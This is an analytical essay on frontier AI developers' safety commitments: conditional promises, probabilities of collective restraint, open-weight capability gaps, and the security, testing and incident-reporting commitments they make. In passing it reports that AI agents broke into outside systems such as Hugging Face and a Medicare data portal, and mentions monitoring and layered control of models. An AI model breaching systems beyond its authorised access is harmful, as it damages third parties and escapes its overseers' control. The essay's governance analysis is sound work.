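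Goodman and colleagues' test can still help a developer or a government decide whether to restrict a model. Anyone can now get the capabilities of the best open-weight model, so a restriction helps only with uses that need a better one. For writing exploits, the gap between the best open-weight model and the frontier was wide in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The gap almost closed at the end of August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

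The upper end of the range is as hard to find for AI as it was for computers. Nobody knows what ExploitBench score an attacker needs to do serious damage, and that score depends on the target. The print-management campaign needed only a cheap open-weight model and flaws that were already public. For attacks like that, the range had closed before GLM-5.3 was available, so restricting the best models could not have prevented them.

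Whoever decides when to lift a restriction also needs evidence from someone without a stake in the answer. In 2001 computer makers told officials that very fast servers would soon be widely available, and officials raised the limit without checking. But the officials who revised the satellite limit in 2020 obtained the images and had them measured. AI developers who want to sell a restricted model have the same incentive to overstate what their rivals already offer, and government tests of open-weight models are one way to check their claims.

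## Which commitments stay binding once many developers can do the same

A promise to withhold a dangerous capability protects people only while every developer that has the capability withholds it. If one of them publishes its model's weights, anyone can use the capability.

If each of *n* developers independently holds back with probability *p*, the chance that they all hold back is p^n. When *p* is 0.95, that chance is 0.81 for four developers but 0.21 for thirty. For thirty developers to match the 0.81, each would have to hold back with probability 0.993.

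Developers watch one another and often face the same laws, customers and critics, so their decisions are not independent. They may all hold back or all give way. If four developers each have a 0.95 chance of holding back, the chance that all four do so is between 0.80 and 0.95, however their decisions are linked. With thirty such developers, the chance that all of them hold back could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. A small group can therefore be fairly reliable without coordination, but a large one needs something that makes its members act alike, such as a law that covers all of them.

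Developers also differ in how careful they are. If three hold back with probability 0.99 and a fourth with probability 0.5, the chance that all four hold back is 0.49. Making the three careful developers perfectly reliable would raise that chance only to 0.50, while persuading the fourth to hold back with probability 0.8 would raise it to 0.78. When developers judge the danger differently, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to publish, even if they all want to avoid harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016.

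### Weakest links and work that one party can finish

Economists call a benefit that everyone shares, whether or not they paid for it, a *public good*. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that such goods combine people's efforts in different ways. On a low island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. If x₁ to xₙ are the landowners' efforts, everyone's protection is

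min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Other goods depend only on the best effort. If several teams look for a cure for a disease, everyone can use the best cure that any team finds, so the benefit is

max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Withholding a capability works only if every developer who has it does so, whereas one developer is enough to repair a flaw in widely used software. So as hacking ability spreads to more developers, restraint becomes less reliable, but somebody is more likely to find and repair any given flaw.

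The comparison makes repair look simpler than it is, because each user still has to install the patch. But failing to install a patch mainly endangers the organisation and its customers, while a developer that publishes dangerous weights puts everyone at risk.

### How the companies' promises changed

Sixteen AI companies made the broadest promise of restraint at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as Computer Weekly reported, and others joined by February 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models, decide what level of risk was intolerable and publish a plan for staying below it. A company that could not keep a model's risks below that level would not develop or deploy the model.

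The promise made no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead. But each company set its own limit, and nobody could punish a company for ignoring it. Since then, the leading developers have written *conditional commitments*, promises that depend on what their rivals do.

| Date | Document | What happens if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic still pauses if its own safeguards are inadequate |
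| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | No exception |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival creates serious risk by passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, on four conditions |
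| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic promises the strictest measures only if it is well ahead or its rivals take them too |

OpenAI's clause applies when another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, made the more basic objection that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" even if no rival misbehaves, because it mostly left open how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

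Anthropic made a larger change. In its original policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

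An appendix describes when Anthropic will nevertheless hold itself to a stricter standard:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does.
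- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises leave out the most likely case, in which several developers have similar models and at least one is careless. They also cover less than they appear to, because a "highly capable" model means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. None of the policy's capability thresholds concerns hacking, so the promises would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview because it was good at writing exploits. Anthropic could also seldom be sure of a long lead, since OpenAI released a model with similar hacking ability two weeks after Mythos Preview.

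The two companies' clauses also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has dropped theirs, so the safeguards stay in place when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it often won't have. Without that evidence, it is free to choose whether to delay. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

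OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the April 2025 framework when it rated the Astra model "Critical" for hacking, the first model to get that rating.

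### The case for conditional promises, and the case against

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The first part of this argument is hard to dispute when the commitment is to withhold a capability. Once a rival has published equivalent weights, restricting a model gives little protection and may keep a useful tool from defenders.

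A conditional promise can also encourage cooperation. If a developer credibly promises to be as careful as its rivals, those rivals have less reason to fear that they will lose their position by being cautious. A company that would abandon an absolute promise under pressure does better to say so in advance, since governments can then plan for it.

The main objection is that each developer can cite another's weak safeguards to justify its own. A company that wants to release a model has to judge whether its rivals' safeguards are adequate, usually with incomplete information and a financial interest in finding them poor. If every company promises only to match its least careful rival, a single careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

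Under Anthropic's policy, if the company justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, explain how that affected its decision, and describe what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison with other developers plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it. Outsiders can then see the company's justification, but they still can't check most of the comparison.

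The excuse also suits some risks much better than others. The damage from OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would have been the same even if every other developer had been equally careless. A rival's lapse is a poor reason for a developer to stop monitoring its agents or guarding its unreleased models. Conditional clauses would be easier to defend if they applied only to capabilities that people can already get elsewhere.

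Developers have recently tightened their precautions without waiting for everyone else. GLM-5.3 arguably gave OpenAI grounds to use its clause, since nobody can keep comparable safeguards on published weights. But four days after Z.ai announced the model, OpenAI tightened its precautions instead. Axios reported that the company had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment, was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run (a form of training by trial and error) on hold, and was monitoring its models more closely.

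The new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The formula for a follower's waiting time can convert this into a delay. If the cost of computing for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer that must pay 1.2 times as much reaches it ln(1.2)/ln(6) years later, or about five weeks. The delay would be shorter if the extra computing is needed for only part of OpenAI's work. Five weeks matters if a rival is two weeks behind, but much less if the rival is 4 to 7 months behind.

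Anthropic announced a similar sacrifice on 30 November. It delayed its newest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it because its safeguards against misuse were not good enough for a model that capable (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic could extend the delay if the safeguards are still inadequate in January. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect a short delay to cost the company much.

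Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a theory of how one company's restraint can spread, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He also admits that the leading company has the most influence over others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

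These cases show that a developer can restrain itself for weeks without unacceptable losses, but not that it would do so for a year while a careless rival took its customers. Both companies also had selfish reasons for restraint, since their own models had broken into outside systems. Amodei himself wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and to limit the pace of development.

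### Six kinds of commitment

Commitments differ in how much damage one defector can do.

| Commitment | Who must comply | What one defection does | Cost of complying | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a capability | Every developer that has it | Ends the protection, permanently if the defector publishes weights | Lost sales and users | Each government, over its own developers |
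| Testing models and publishing results | Each developer, for its own models | Leaves the defector's models unexamined | Staff time, sometimes a delayed release | Governments, though outsiders can test open-weight models themselves |
| Securing weights | Everyone who holds unpublished weights with the capability | Gives the capability to whoever steals it | High, and higher against stronger thieves | Governments, through inspections and security rules |
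| Reporting incidents | Each developer, for its own incidents | Hides some incidents, while other reports stay useful | Little money, but some embarrassment | Governments, through fines |
| Checks by a few suppliers | Sellers of synthetic DNA or chips, and services that host models | Gives buyers a way around the checks if they can find it | Moderate, spread over many customers | Governments of the countries where they sell |
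| Finished repairs | Users, who must install them | Exposes mainly the user who did not install | Mostly paid already, apart from upkeep | Organisations and device makers, for their own systems |

The commitment to withhold models is the most fragile, because it fails if any developer with similar capabilities publishes, and a published model stays public. A government can forbid its own companies to publish, but not a company in another country. The commitment is still useful for the newest capabilities, which few developers have.

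A commitment to **testing** is less vulnerable to defectors. If one developer refuses to test its models, the results for other developers' models are still valid and useful. But companies can be slow to start voluntary testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

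Companies can also loosen a testing promise that proves inconvenient. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of its quarterly tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff could spend more time on better tests. The explanation is reasonable, and outsiders learned of the lapse only because Anthropic published it. But a developer that writes its own promise and judges whether it has kept it can find a reasonable explanation for loosening it, so testing is more dependable when someone else sets the terms.

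Anthropic now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Open-weight models lag behind frontier models in hacking by about as long, so Anthropic could describe a new danger just as an open-weight model begins to pose it. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem by requiring a separate analysis whenever the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

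The voluntary accord that six companies made with the White House in September 2026 is wider. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control. The company monitors its models, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. Basu (2026) summarised one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

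Both leading companies have since let outsiders work inside them. Johnson reported that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR and three other research organisations, and describes rules on conflicts of interest and how the assessors can publish their findings.

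METR's presence at both companies could help with conditional promises, which depend on knowing what rivals do. An evaluator that has seen two developers' safeguards could confirm that both meet a standard without revealing either company's secrets. But few such evaluators exist, and thirty developers would need many more. A careless developer could also refuse to let evaluators in.

**Securing weights** resembles withholding because one theft can spread a capability, though a thief may keep the model secret. Strong security is costly, and companies have lowered their aims when the cost was high. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from many people getting around the model's safeguards, and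 that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. That may be right, but the timing illustrates how easily a company can adjust its requirements to fit what it can achieve.

Security gets easier in one way as models spread, because only the newest and unreleased models still need strong protection, and few developers have those. Anthropic also expects security to cost less under a credible regulatory system, because companies within it would not need to protect their weights from one another.

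**Incident reports** are useful even if some developers stay silent, because everyone can learn from each reported failure. One company's disclosure can also prompt another's. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Mascellino counted four such cases at Anthropic and noted that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

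Voluntary reports can still come late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in November. Laws can set short reporting deadlines that bind a company even if its rivals report nothing. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet its duties under Californian and European law, and it has to satisfy those laws whatever its competitors do. However, the promises a law enforces can be weak. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the companies write the frameworks and could presumably include a clause that relaxes their commitments in response to rivals.

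Checks by suppliers, such as the screening of DNA orders, don't depend on the developers. In AI, the closest equivalents are the services that host and run models for others. OpenAI wants governments to impose security duties on these services. They could check their customers and stop obvious attacks, even if the model's developer has no safeguards.

How well such a check works depends on what the supplier can see. A company that rents out chips may know much less than a DNA supplier, perhaps only that someone is running a program, and a group with its own chips needs no host. Websites that distribute models could also act as checkpoints. Özcan and colleagues described Hugging Face as a central repository, with more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. If it refused to carry a dangerous model, casual users would lose the most convenient source, but determined attackers would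 find copies elsewhere. Checks by hosts and websites are therefore worth having against careless or unskilled people, but are less reliable against organised groups.

Finished software repairs are the most durable because a developer that later abandons its commitments cannot undo them, though new software brings new flaws. Published safety work has a similar advantage. If one developer publishes a better way to detect misuse, every later developer can use it without repeating the research.

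### Whether norms reach late arrivals

Safety norms matter most for the last developers to reach a capability, because one of them can undo the restraint of all the others. The most informative case is Z.ai, which, as Zhipu, was among the first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments. It promised to publish a safety framework and stay within its own risk limits. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not among the 16.

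Two years later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without the promised framework, so its signature evidently had little effect on the release. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking requests that SaferAI could not finish the test. Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

Z.ai behaved differently two months later, when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and in October Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. These precautions resemble those of American companies. The examples set at the frontier may have influenced both developers, though each could also have been responding to its own test results or to pressure at home. Neither company withheld the weights permanently.

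The problem extends beyond China. Meta and the French developer Mistral both signed the commitments at Seoul. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had published only a system for moderating users' requests, without tests for dangerous capabilities.

Developers that reach these capabilities later have reasons to do less about safety. A smaller company has fewer staff for testing, and it may attract users because its models refuse fewer requests. If it publishes its models' weights, it can't use several of the usual safeguards. It can also argue that it adds little risk when similar models are already public. The conditional clauses in the leading developers' own commitments rest on the same reasoning, so American developers are poorly placed to object to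 it.

Amodei's channels of influence probably work less well on developers abroad. A rival in San Francisco loses recruits to Anthropic and hears why, but a developer in Beijing hires mostly from a different pool. Customers may have more influence, since a bank or government agency abroad can ask for test results before it uses a model. The European Union can also set conditions for companies that want to sell there. Mistral reportedly agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which advises developers of both open-weight and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release.

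China's government could do much more than foreign customers to get Chinese developers to hold back. According to The Next Web, Xi Jinping has supported open weights while also stressing human control over AI. A Chinese rule requiring tests for hacking and biological risks before publication would apply to Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba at once. It would help by making their decisions less independent, since a single authority would be asking all of them to hold back.

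In the meantime, the leading developers can make precautions easier to copy. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. A new developer can add a tool like Shieldstral to its service without building a large safety team, but the tool would not restrict people who run the developer's weights elsewhere.
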